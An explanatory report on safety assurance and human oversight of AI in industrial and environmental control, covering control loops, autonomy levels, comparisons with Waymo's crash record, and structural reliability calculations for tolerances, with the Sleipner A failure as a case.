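# Safety assurance and human oversight of AI in industrial and environmental control

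## What AI does in plants, waterworks and engineering design

Industrial and environmental control keeps physical processes in the state engineers want, such as a reactor at the right temperature or drinking water with enough chlorine. Operational technology, meaning the computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and run physical equipment, has done most of this work for decades, largely by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems. Engineers can also use AI much earlier, during design, to help work out limits on which safety will later depend, such as how far a steel beam may sit from its planned position or how much of a pollutant a plant may release.

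Safety assurance means showing with evidence that an AI system is acceptably safe for its use. Human oversight means that operators, engineers and regulators check the system and correct it. Both depend on where in the plant the AI is used and what happens to its output, so a plant with no AI is a useful starting point.

### A heated tank and its controls

For example, a steam coil might keep a tank of liquid at 80 °C (an invented figure). A thermometer, the sensor, sends its reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the set point, or target value, and sends a command to an actuator, here the motor on the steam valve. More steam warms the liquid, the thermometer reading rises, and the cycle repeats. The US standards institute NIST describes this control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology security and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

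The usual controller for such a job is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes its command from one short formula. Write e for the error, the set point minus the reading. The valve opening u is then

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

An engineer chooses the three constants. Kp weights the present error, Ki the error that has built up so far, and Kd how fast the error is changing. If the liquid is at 76 °C, the error is 4 degrees, and with Kp at 5 per cent of valve travel per degree, the proportional term alone contributes 20 per cent. The integral term keeps adding steam while any shortfall lasts, and the derivative term reduces the steam when the liquid is warming fast. A second loop can sit above this one, with a supervisory program that raises or lowers the 80 °C set point through the day. This upper loop is one of the places where AI is used.

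Now suppose the liquid starts to decompose at 120 °C. The British safety regulator HSE distinguishes normal operating limits, within which the ordinary controller works, from safe operating limits, which protective equipment keeps the plant from exceeding. An alarm at 90 °C alerts the operator that the tank has left its normal range, and the operator can shut the steam valve from the control room. If the temperature keeps rising, a safety instrumented system cuts off the steam at 105 °C. This separate set of sensors, logic and actuators is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or contained. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes the same order, followed by relief valves and then dikes in case the automatic shutdown fails too.

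The separation matters because a fault in the ordinary controller should not disable the shutdown. Historically, the two were not connected. NIST notes that some newer products join them, although the safety part must still meet the same international standard.

HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly to one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best. So if the ordinary controller let the tank overheat once in ten years, and the operator missed one alarm in ten, the safety instrumented system would have to act about once a century. With a worse controller, it would have to act more often. HSE therefore expects designers to take account of how the ordinary controller fails, even where nobody relies on it for safety. The same must hold for a controller that uses AI, because it can make a plant more dangerous without interfering with the shutdown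 system.

### Programmed controllers and learned models

An engineer can read the PID formula and work out what the valve will do for any history of readings. Engineers can't read a learned model this way, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules they wrote. The fullest recent account of the consequences is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, which the safety consultancy Adelard completed in March 2026 for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

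Adelard mainly argues that the training data take the place of the specification. Anyone who could state the right output for every input would do better to write ordinary software, so people tend to choose AI where they cannot write a complete specification. Models are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a fault in conventional code can usually correct that part and show that the rest still works, whereas retraining a model can change its output for every input, including those it handled correctly before. Adelard mostly assumes models whose training stops before deployment, since the safety case for a model that keeps learning in service would have to cover everything it might become.

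One of several kinds of learned model used in plants is the predictor, which takes in readings and produces a forecast, a classification or an estimate. The German chemical maker Evonik built one by simulating more than a million operating states of a plant with conventional physics-based software, then training models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. It used simulations because historical records cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in. The engineers first checked the simulation against real operating data, which was necessary because a model trained on a simulation will copy its mistakes.

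Reinforcement learning produces a learned controller, one that chooses actions or set points. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain it with a process much like the heated tank. The state x is a temperature and a concentration. An action u is a setting such as "high coolant flow", and every step carries a cost for straying from the target or for using energy. Chance plays a part too: high coolant flow might lower the temperature with probability 0.9 and leave it where it was with probability 0.1. By trying actions, often in a simulator, the algorithm looks for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, that will

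minimise E[ Σ cost(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(xₜ within limits) ≥ 1 − δ at every step t

Here E is the expected value, P is probability, and δ is the chance of a breach that the designer accepts. Choosing δ is a safety decision, because with δ at 0.01 and one step a minute, the condition would permit an average of about 14 minutes a day outside the limits. Bloor and colleagues add that a common form of constrained reinforcement learning keeps to its limits only on average, which they consider typically insufficient for most engineering systems. Standard formulations also don't guarantee that the process will settle at its set point. This may help explain why so much of the research they review keeps the PID controller and uses learning to tune it or to choose the set points it follows.

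Agents, a newer kind of AI, are software that uses a large language model or other learned models to choose actions and carry them out. A large language model is a learned model that responds to ordinary language. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies discuss both agents and language models in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They point out that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can bring different answers. They describe predictors as running near the equipment and language models as running mostly in the business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

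### Four jobs

The kind of model settles less than one might expect. A good deal more turns on the job that its output does.

AI may set a number in advance, such as a tolerance (how far a built or manufactured part may deviate from its specified size or position) or a release limit (the greatest amount or concentration of a pollutant that a site may lawfully emit over a stated period). Weeks or months can pass before anyone acts on the number, which leaves time to check it. Adelard observes that many proposed nuclear uses of AI are in design and maintenance, where engineers may find it more feasible to verify an output before using it. But a wrong tolerance sets off no alarm and can remain in the drawings for years.

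AI may instead estimate a quantity that sensors do not measure directly. For example, a laboratory may need hours to report a product's purity, but a predictor can infer it from temperatures, pressures and flows, which are measured every second. Engineers call such a predictor a soft sensor. A waterworks could use one to estimate the level of a pollutant in its outflow between samples.

Steering a process means choosing valve positions or set points while the plant runs. The remaining job is to act as part of a safety function. A safety function is an action, such as cutting the steam at 105 °C, meant to prevent or limit a specific harm.

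A model can move from one of these jobs to another without being changed. For example, a model might estimate the temperature in a corner of a tank where no thermometer fits. If its output is only shown on a screen, the model provides an estimate. If the output feeds the steam controller, the model helps control the process. If it feeds the shutdown logic, the model becomes part of a safety function, because HSE treats every element that a safety function needs, including the power supply, as safety related.

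That last connection is the hard one to justify. Adelard judges it currently infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software, whether measured in failures per demand or per year. Part of the difficulty, already identified in IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), is that the methods used to produce AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so a developer cannot simply show compliance and has to argue for safety in some other way. Adelard does not rule out AI in nuclear operations, because in some cases it may remove more risk than it adds, but the argument then has to rest on the whole system around the model.

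### Four levels of autonomy

Adelard also sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they can do without a person: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. The AI takes action only at the last two levels.

An information system gives operators facts and leaves the interpretation to them. Examples include a language model that finds the right page of a plant's procedures and software that gathers readings into one display. Adelard worries most about omissions at this level, because an operator can check a wrong figure against another instrument but may never notice a missing one.

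Advisory systems go further and suggest what to do, but a person must actively accept the suggestion before anything happens. Adelard puts AI for design and predictive maintenance in this category, so a model that proposes a tolerance is advisory. Evonik's predictor is too. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, it recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, and the operators decide. The company reports about 6 per cent less steam per unit of product in the first applications, and a cut of more than 8.8 per cent in carbon dioxide emissions. Advice is harder to check than information because the operator has to judge the reasons behind a recommendation, and the model may not provide reliable ones.

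With limited control, the AI acts on its own within a narrow scope, such as one actuator or a parameter that it may move up to a preset limit, while an operator watches and can intervene. One example would be a learned controller that could shift the tank's set point between 75 and 85 °C. Another appears to be the controller that handles two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan. That controller is now a routine part of operations there, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* A narrow output makes it fairly easy to list the ways the AI can fail (too high, too low). Predicting when it will fail remains difficult, and Adelard warns that sensitivity to noise in the readings can cause oscillations.

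Full autonomy means planning complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems with little oversight, as an agent would if it started up a whole chemical unit by itself. The closest case to this in the 2026 trade press is a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) gives the companies' account, in which AI agents both recommend and take decisions to resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Operators remain, each with a wider span of responsibility, so this is a move towards full autonomy but not yet an example of it. Honeywell presents it partly as a way for less experienced operators to run plants as veterans would. Adelard sees a problem with this because less experienced operators are also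 less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. Until assurance methods improve a great deal, it expects full autonomy to stay confined to uses with no safety significance, or to places where something physical limits the harm, as when a robot works in an enclosed space.

These levels measure how independently an AI system acts, not how much harm it could cause. Bad advice about the strength of a pressure vessel could do far more damage than a learned controller with full command of an office fan.

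### How widely companies use AI in 2026

Process control gets the most attention of these uses of AI, but the figures for it need careful interpretation. *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, published by Chemical Processing in 2026, reports a survey of 400 energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries by Schneider Electric, which sells automation. The survey put their companies' average autonomy at 3.52 out of 5. But a plant could score 3 without using any learned model, because ordinary PID loops earn a 2 on the survey's scale and programmed responses to known faults earn a 3.

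Other evidence suggests that adoption is at a much earlier stage. *The Truth about AI in Process Manufacturing* (Brown, 2026), a study for the software vendor Datacor, surveyed more than 250 companies with revenue under $300 million and found that many chemical firms were still planning or running early pilots. Larger firms are also cautious. Evonik and Siemens, which are jointly developing autonomous plant technology, start new functions in an observing or advisory mode before letting them act within defined safety boundaries. Learned controllers do steer processes routinely in some places, such as Yokkaichi, but this seems to be the exception.

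Prediction is better established. CISA and its partners write that critical infrastructure engineers have used machine learning and statistical models for many years. They describe predictive models as the typical AI technique close to the process, used to flag early signs of equipment trouble and forecast maintenance. They give no adoption rates and do not single out soft sensors.

AI's use in safety functions is less clear. The same agencies list "maintaining a known safe state", which is close to a safety function, among the tasks of small pre-trained models in local controllers, but their list mixes established uses with potential ones. Routine use in this role would be surprising, given Adelard's view of what AI components can achieve.

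The surveys by Schneider and Brown do not report separately on AI that sets tolerances or release limits, and they do not cover waterworks. It is therefore unclear how often AI does those jobs in 2026.

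## How these decisions differ from driving a car

Self-driving cars probably have the fullest public safety record of any AI that controls machinery. Whether industrial AI can be judged the same way, by letting it run and counting the accidents, depends on the kind of decision it makes.

This section compares a car's decision whether to brake at a junction with three industrial decisions (all figures are invented). An engineer accepts a model's advice that the steel beams of a new hall may sit up to 15 mm from their planned positions (a tolerance). A regulator uses a model to work out that a sewage works may discharge water containing up to 5 mg of ammonia per litre (a release limit). A learned controller raises the set point of the heated tank from 80 to 84 °C.

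### Waymo's crash record

The newest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was also 82 per cent lower for crashes that set off an airbag, and 95 per cent lower for crashes with a serious injury or a death.

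The advantage varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, while its own cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. The smaller reduction makes sense because a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo gets these figures by counting the crashes that it must report to the US road safety regulator. It takes the human rates from police reports and official mileage for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It scales up the human injury figure because police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

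*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result using a different method. The researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind about 40 per cent less often.

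One objection to the injury figures is that many of the cars were empty, with nobody inside to hurt. This weakens the figures but does not overturn them. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found no passengers in 45 per cent of the crashes that Waymo reported. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several operators. Sixty-six per cent of crashes of human-driven cars injured someone, compared with 28 per cent of driverless ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Jang's figures cover how bad the crashes were but not how often they happened. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show about the same reduction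 as injury crashes.

A more basic problem, according to Teoh and colleagues, is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without being safe. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to give a separate result on deaths. Hawkins notes that the crash data rarely include incidents like one in March 2026, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Even so, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets they use.

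### Why one plant cannot produce such a record

Waymo could measure this difference because it runs about 3,000 similar cars in places where human drivers crash fairly often. Its 271.3 million miles amount to about 13.6 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour. A single plant running continuously would take more than 1,500 years to accumulate that many hours.

The number of accidents matters as well as the hours. Waymo's mileage would have produced about 1,020 injury crashes at human rates, so its total of about 180 is clearly lower. The heated tank might overheat once in ten years with its ordinary controller. If a learned controller doubled that rate, the tank would still have about an 82 per cent chance of not overheating in the first year, compared with 90 per cent under the old controller. A first year without overheating would therefore be almost no evidence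 of which controller was safer.

Buildings are a more extreme case, since most halls exist only once. A release limit may apply to one works on one river.

Pooling records from many sites would help, particularly for mass-produced equipment such as standard chillers. But two chemical plants rarely share the same pipework, raw materials and instruments, so a controller that is safe in one may not be safe in the other. Pooling also requires companies to report their operating hours along with their accidents. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that counting the US crash reports cannot show which system is riskier, because a system that operates more has more chances to produce an incident. Even in driving, Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage.

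If many plants did share one model, their records would be easier to combine, but one bad update could affect all of them at once. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, describes the same danger for cars, where a software update could cause a cluster of crashes that past averages would not predict.

Plants and buildings also lack a good baseline of human performance to compare an AI with. Even the driving baseline is open to dispute, because it is unclear whether a new robotaxi should be compared with all cars or only with new ones that have the same safety features. When an AI chooses a set point, engineers would naturally compare it with the existing controller and the operators who supervise it. They can compare energy use or temperature swings within weeks, but explosions are too rare to compare. When an AI chooses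 a tolerance, engineers can check the number against a conventional calculation, but they are unlikely to know how many structural failures to expect per thousand tolerances set by people. Regulators who compare a new release limit with the old one have a similar gap in their knowledge.

Without a baseline, a developer can't show that the AI is better than a person, and must instead show that the risk is below a level society accepts. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls this level the tolerable risk and points out that it varies by use.

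### Harm that appears late or cannot be traced

If an automated car fails to brake, the harm usually follows within seconds. US companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This rule connects most crashes to the system that was driving, but it does not determine who was to blame. The International Transport Forum warns that when an automated car brakes for no good reason, investigators may blame the driver behind it.

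Such a window would not work for a beam, which could be badly placed and still hold for thirty years before failing under unusually heavy snow. By then, investigators might also find corrosion, poor welds or an extra load that a later owner had put on the roof. They might still be able to show that the tolerance was too generous if someone had kept the drawings and the calculation.

Harm from a release limit is harder still to trace, because it may appear only as a small rise in the rate of an illness. Suppose a limit is slightly too high and raises yearly cases from 100 to 101 per 100,000 people. A town of 50,000 would then expect 50.5 cases a year instead of 50, while chance alone moves the count by about seven in a typical year. Nobody could identify the extra case, or even show from the town's records that there was one. The pollutant may also come from several factories and farms along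 the same river.

A set point can cause both kinds of harm. If the tank overheats within the hour, the plant's logs will show what the controller did. If the extra four degrees speed up corrosion, a leak might appear years later, after thousands of other changes to the set point.

When harm appears late, a year without accidents is weak evidence of safety, so most of the checking has to happen before anyone uses the model's output. Engineers can also look for earlier signs of trouble by surveying the beams' actual positions, sampling the river sediment, or counting how often the tank passes its 90 °C alarm. To trace a failure later, they would need to keep the model version, its data and its assumptions for as long as harm could still appear. For a building, that may be longer than the software company stays in business.

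### Time to act and chances to undo

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers more than 13 metres every second. A person has no time to approve each braking decision, and even someone who is supposed to take over may react too late. The International Transport Forum considers sudden handovers especially risky because the person may not understand what has gone wrong and the situation was already too hard for the AI. Safety assurance for a driverless car therefore depends heavily on the car itself.

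The engineer and the regulator have weeks or months to decide. They can require someone to approve the number before it takes effect, and they can ask a second team to repeat the calculation by another method. The tank allows less time, but it warms slowly enough for an operator to notice and respond. The fastest industrial control loops leave people as little time as a car does. Extra time helps only if the reviewer has an independent way to find mistakes.

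How easily a decision can be reversed is separate from how much time there is to make it. An operator can return the set point to 80 °C in a moment, but cannot undo a reaction that has already run out of control. Moving a beam is far more expensive after the roof is on than while the beam hangs from a crane. A long-lived pollutant stays in the sediment even if regulators later tighten the release limit. The best time for a thorough check is just before the decision becomes hard to reverse, such as before the crew fixes the steel or the regulator issues the permit.

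Cars have a version of this problem, because a company can change the software of its whole fleet without fixing the fault. Hawkins reports that Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, and that further incidents followed the recall.

### Severity and who bears the risk

A single failure at a chemical plant can harm many more people than a car crash usually does, although plenty of set points could do little damage at worst, such as making an office too warm. The National Academies define safety risk by both the frequency and severity of harm, so the measure covers frequent car crashes and a rare nuclear meltdown. But two equal risks can produce very different accident records. An accident that kills one person every year has the same average toll as one that kills a hundred people once a century, yet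 the rarer accident could go decades without happening.

This is a reason to demand more evidence for AI where one failure could be catastrophic. The International Transport Forum reports a similar view that railways are simpler to automate than roads, but tolerance for flawed AI might be lower because one derailment can be so severe.

An average can also hide who is at risk. The International Transport Forum gives the example of automated cars that reduce deaths overall but whose remaining victims are mostly children or emergency workers. Waymo's figures offer some reassurance because they cover people outside cars separately. Injury crashes were 93 per cent lower for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists.

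With industrial decisions, the people who benefit are often not the people at risk. A loose tolerance saves the builder money but endangers whoever uses the building later. A loose release limit saves the plant money but puts people and wildlife downstream at risk. The workers nearest the equipment usually face most of the risk from a set point, and neighbours share it if the plant holds something toxic. Whoever assures these decisions should estimate the risk to each group separately and get a review from someone who gains nothing from looser values.

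### When stopping is dangerous

A car that meets a problem it can't handle can often pull over. In what engineers call a minimum risk manoeuvre, it switches on its hazard lights, slows down, steers to a safe place if it can, and stops. The International Transport Forum calls such a system fail-safe because after a fault it stops its normal work and moves to a safe state. The method isn't perfect even for cars, because a stopped car may still be in the path of traffic, as the one in Austin was in the path of an ambulance.

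A heated tank is easy to stop because it cools once the steam is cut, but a sewage works is not, because sewage keeps arriving. At Seattle's West Point plant in February 2017, the power failed at the same time as float switches that should have detected high water. Stormwater's *When the Treatment Plant Stops Working* describes how nine night staff, already dealing with large storm flows, could not respond fast enough to prevent an emergency shutdown. Millions of gallons of untreated sewage and stormwater went into Puget Sound. CBS News' *8 Million Gallons Of Sewage Ends Up In Merrimack River After Storm* reports that a storm cut the power to a Massachusetts works for 13 hours and 8 million gallons of raw sewage entered the river.

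A treatment plant can also fail partially. When a wastewater plant in Portland, Maine, lost power in 2020, its backup generator also failed, although it had passed its weekly and monthly tests. The Press Herald reported that solids still settled out, but the water then flowed through the aeration tanks without air and through the disinfection stage without chemicals.

These were electrical failures and did not involve AI, but a learned controller that shut down the works whenever it was uncertain could have the same effect. The City of Santa Barbara's *17 Utility Power Failure (SCE)*, a procedure for its sewage works, requires treatment to continue even without mains power. A plant like this needs to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working fully after a fault, or at least fail-degraded, meaning it keeps working at a reduced but safe level.

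Furnaces are also difficult because they stay hot after the burners go out. In a furnace that heats oil inside steel tubes, the hot brickwork can overheat the tubes if the oil stops moving. A safe shutdown therefore cuts the fuel but keeps the oil flowing for a while. Relighting the furnace is also hazardous because unburnt gas may have collected inside.

Switching off the AI in a driverless car means the car has to stop, but operators in a plant can often disconnect the learned controller and let a conventional one run the process. Designers have to show that this handover works in bad conditions, because the AI may be most likely to fail during the same storm or power cut that is already keeping the operators busy.

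Stopping means something different for numbers set in advance than it does for a car. A builder can pause the steelwork while an engineer rechecks a tolerance, but a regulator who withdraws a release limit must replace it, because the plant will keep discharging.

### Where industrial control is easier to assure

Driving poses difficulties that are absent in many plants. The National Academies describe roads as an open world, in which a car will keep encountering objects that were not in its training data. Its camera-based vision can be wrong, particularly in rain, in fog or at night. The car may also have to use this same unreliable vision to judge whether it has left the conditions it was designed for.

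Controlling the tank is much simpler than driving a car. A thermometer measures the dangerous quantity directly, and engineers know which temperatures are safe. They can hold the learned controller to its range of 75 to 85 °C, whatever its model outputs. Trained operators watch the process, whereas a robotaxi's passengers may not know how to drive. The separate trip at 105 °C works without any information about what the AI is doing. A car has no backstop this simple, because deciding when it must brake requires understanding the road.

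A learned controller that only adjusts this tank's set point may therefore be easier to assure than a driverless car, despite having almost no accident record. This depends on the protections working, and having instruments and trained staff, as Seattle's plant did, does not guarantee that they will. It also depends on engineers having anticipated the hazard and a sensor being able to detect it.

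The same protections are less effective when the decision sets a tolerance or a release limit. An instrument can show whether a plant is keeping to a limit of 5 mg of ammonia per litre, but not whether that limit is low enough to protect the river. For these decisions, the main advantage over driving is that there is time to check the number before anyone relies on it.

The table gives typical values for the four decisions, though individual plants and buildings vary widely.

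| | Car braking | Construction tolerance | Release limit | Plant set point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Under a second to seconds | Weeks | Months | Usually minutes |
| Delay before harm | Seconds | Years or decades | Months to decades | Minutes to years |
| Traceable to the decision | Usually | Sometimes, with good records | Rarely | Usually if fast, rarely if slow |
| Similar units and exposure | Thousands of cars, millions of hours | Often one building | One or a few sites | One or a few units |
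| Severity of one failure | Usually a few people | Up to a collapse | Small to widespread | Trivial to catastrophic |
| Reversibility | None after impact | Cheap only before building | Future releases only | Easy until damage begins |
| Who bears the risk | Passengers and other road users | Later occupants | People and wildlife downstream | Workers, sometimes neighbours |
| Baseline | Human crash rates | Conventional calculation | Previous limit | Existing controller and operators |
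| Stopping | Often safe | Pause the work | Needs a replacement limit | Safe for some plants, dangerous for others |

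## Setting tolerances and safety margins in construction

Steel beams vary slightly in size, and builders can't place every beam exactly where the drawing shows it. Engineers set tolerances to limit this variation, and they leave a safety margin by making structures stronger than the expected loads require. If an engineer allows the beams of a new hall to sit up to 15 mm out of place, the margin has to be large enough to cover the effect. An AI that proposes the 15 mm limit or estimates the hall's strength can change the chance of a collapse, and engineers have a standard way to calculate that change.

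### The reliability index

The calculation compares the resistance R, which is the most that a part of the structure can carry, with the load effect S, which is how much it has to carry. The part fails when R is less than S. Engineers can't know either value exactly, because steel varies from batch to batch and they can't predict the heaviest snowfall of the next 50 years. They therefore give each quantity a mean and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely it varies.

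If R and S are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, then

β = (mean R − mean S) / √(σR² + σS²)

probability of failure = Φ(−β)

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. Φ(−β) is the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean.

Suppose a beam's bending resistance has a mean of 160 kilonewton-metres and a standard deviation of 16, while the load effect has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 12. The average margin is 80 and the combined deviation is √(256 + 144) = 20. Dividing the margin by the deviation gives a β of 4.0, which means the beam has about 3 chances in 100,000 of failing.

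Now suppose the builder gets a looser tolerance, which raises the standard deviation of the resistance to 24 but leaves the average at 160. β falls to 2.98 and the probability of failure rises roughly 45-fold, to about 1.4 in 1,000, an increase that comparing only average strengths would not reveal.

A model that overstates R has a similar effect. Suppose it predicts a mean of 160 when the true figure is 152, an error of about 5 per cent. The real β is then 3.6 and the failure probability is about 1.6 in 10,000, five times what the engineer believes.

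How much a tolerance changes σR depends on the material. In *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, Croce, Formichi and Landi treat resistance R as the product of two dimensions and a strength. For steel, they assume that each dimension varies by 3 per cent and the strength by 7 per cent, so R varies by 8.2 per cent. If a looser tolerance doubled the variation in both dimensions, R would vary by about 11 per cent. The strength of concrete varies by 15 to 20 per cent, so the dimensions account for a smaller share of the total variation.

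A misplaced beam can also raise S. If its 1,000 kN load acts 15 mm off a column's centre, the column has to resist an extra 15 kNm of bending.

### Targets and partial factors

The Eurocodes are Europe's shared standards for structural design. Their main standard, EN 1990, sets a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, or about 7 failures in 100,000. If the loads in the example are those of a 50-year life, the original beam meets this target, but the beam with the looser tolerance does not. The beam with the 5 per cent model error also misses it, although the engineer would still calculate a β of 4.0.

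*Reliability*, by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert group, allows an approximate calculation method to overstate β by no more than 5 per cent of the target, which is 0.19 for a target of 3.8. In the example, a 5 per cent error in strength overstates β by 0.4, about twice that limit. A learned model that predicts strength to within 5 per cent can therefore be too inaccurate for this purpose.

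Most engineers never calculate β for an individual beam. They use partial factors, which increase the loads and reduce the strengths by fixed amounts. In its basic form, the check is

1.35 Gk + 1.5 Qk ≤ Rk / γM

Gk is the effect of permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and Qk is the effect of a variable load, such as snow or people. Rk is a cautious value for the resistance, based for concrete and reinforcing bars on a strength that 95 per cent of the material should exceed. The material factor γM is 1.5 for concrete, 1.15 for reinforcing bars and 1.0 for structural steel. If permanent loads cause 40 kNm of bending and snow causes 30 kNm, the design value is 1.35 × 40 + 1.5 × 30 = 99 kNm. A beam whose strength depends on its reinforcing bars would then need an Rk of at least 99 × 1.15, or about 114 kNm.

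These simple factors come close to the target on average but not in every case. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. The average was 3.74, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. Two alternative load formulas used in some countries averaged about 3.5. Köhler and colleagues caution that the absolute values depend heavily on their assumptions, and they know of no evidence that buildings designed with any of the formulas fail more often. When they gave wind, snow and floor loads separate factors, the spread in β fell by about half.

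The unevenness could matter more once AI starts optimising designs. A program that searches thousands of options for the cheapest one that passes the check will favour cases where the factors require the smallest margin, and some of these may have a β near 2.4. Engineers working by hand often round up to the next standard size, so their designs usually exceed the minimum needed to pass.

### Why a small average error can mislead

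Developers usually report a learned model's average accuracy, but for safety, accuracy matters most in the rare cases where a structure is close to failing. In the example, the beam is most likely to fail when its resistance R and the load effect S are both about 109 kNm, which is 3.2 standard deviations below the mean of R and 2.4 above the mean of S. Only about one beam in 1,450 is that weak, so a training set of 1,000 beams would have an even chance of containing none.

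An average can also hide large errors. If a model is off by 0.5 per cent on 990 test joints and overstates the strength of ten unusual joints by 40 per cent, its average error is only 0.9 per cent. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) makes this point mathematically for surrogates, fast models used in place of slow simulations. A surrogate distorts the estimated failure probability only where its error turns a safe case into a failure or the reverse. Its accuracy therefore matters near the boundary between the two, and low error elsewhere does not help.

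Even a model with no such weak spot can mislead if people use it to pick the best option. Concrete producers have to release a new mix before they know its strength, because the deciding test takes place after 28 days, when the concrete is already in the building. Upadhye (2026) studied this decision in *Releasing Low-Carbon Concrete Mixes on Model Predictions*, using data on 103 laboratory mixes. Upadhye trained a model on 40 of them and used it to choose from the other 63. The model picked the mix with the lowest carbon emissions among those it rated at least 90 per cent likely to reach the required strength of 35 megapascals (MPa).

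Over 300 repetitions, the model's typical error was only 0.9 MPa, although the mixes' strengths varied by 7.8 MPa. It gave the mixes it selected an average probability of 98.5 per cent of being strong enough, but only 72.7 per cent were. Low-carbon mixes tend to contain less cement, and a weak one passes the model's test only if the model overstates its strength. Choosing the lowest-carbon mix that passes therefore tends to favour mixes whose strength the model has overstated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

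A plain safety margin worked much better than the model's own probabilities. Upadhye tried requiring the predicted strength to exceed 35 MPa by 4 MPa, a margin taken from a European standard, or by 8.3 MPa, from an American one. No mix chosen this way failed in the laboratory data. When Upadhye simulated large differences between delivered batches, 91 and 99 per cent of these mixes still complied, respectively, compared with 60 per cent of those chosen using the model's probabilities. The margins raised carbon from 164 kg per cubic metre to about 220 and 276 kg. A statistical method that guaranteed a failure rate of at most 10 per cent also stayed within that limit, but it approved a mix in only 14.6 per cent of cases. The mixes came from a single laboratory, so the percentages may not carry over to other producers, but the same selection effect could arise whenever a model both rates the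 options and picks the one with the lowest carbon or cost.

### The loss of Sleipner A

Margins of this size cover ordinary variation and small errors, but not a badly wrong calculation like the one made for the Norwegian offshore platform Sleipner A. Its designers used conventional software, not AI.

The platform was to stand on a concrete base with 24 hollow cells, each 12 metres across, which kept it afloat during construction. On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the base in a fjord to prepare it for the deck. According to the University of Notre Dame, this was the most severe test for the cells because they would never again be so deep in the water. A cell wall gave way and the base sank. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, reports that nobody was injured. The loss was about $700 million.

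The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, their model had 23,000 pieces. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF found that the model underestimated the shear stresses at the tricells, the triangular joints where the cells met, by 47 per cent. Shear stresses tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next.

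Mistakes in the reinforcement made this worse. Statoil, the platform's operator, found that nobody had designed the tricell joint separately, so it had only the same shear reinforcement as the walls between the cells. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* adds that the stirrups, the steel links that resist shear, stopped just below where the wall failed. The builder's investigation reached the same main conclusion. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that tests on eight full-scale sections then confirmed it.

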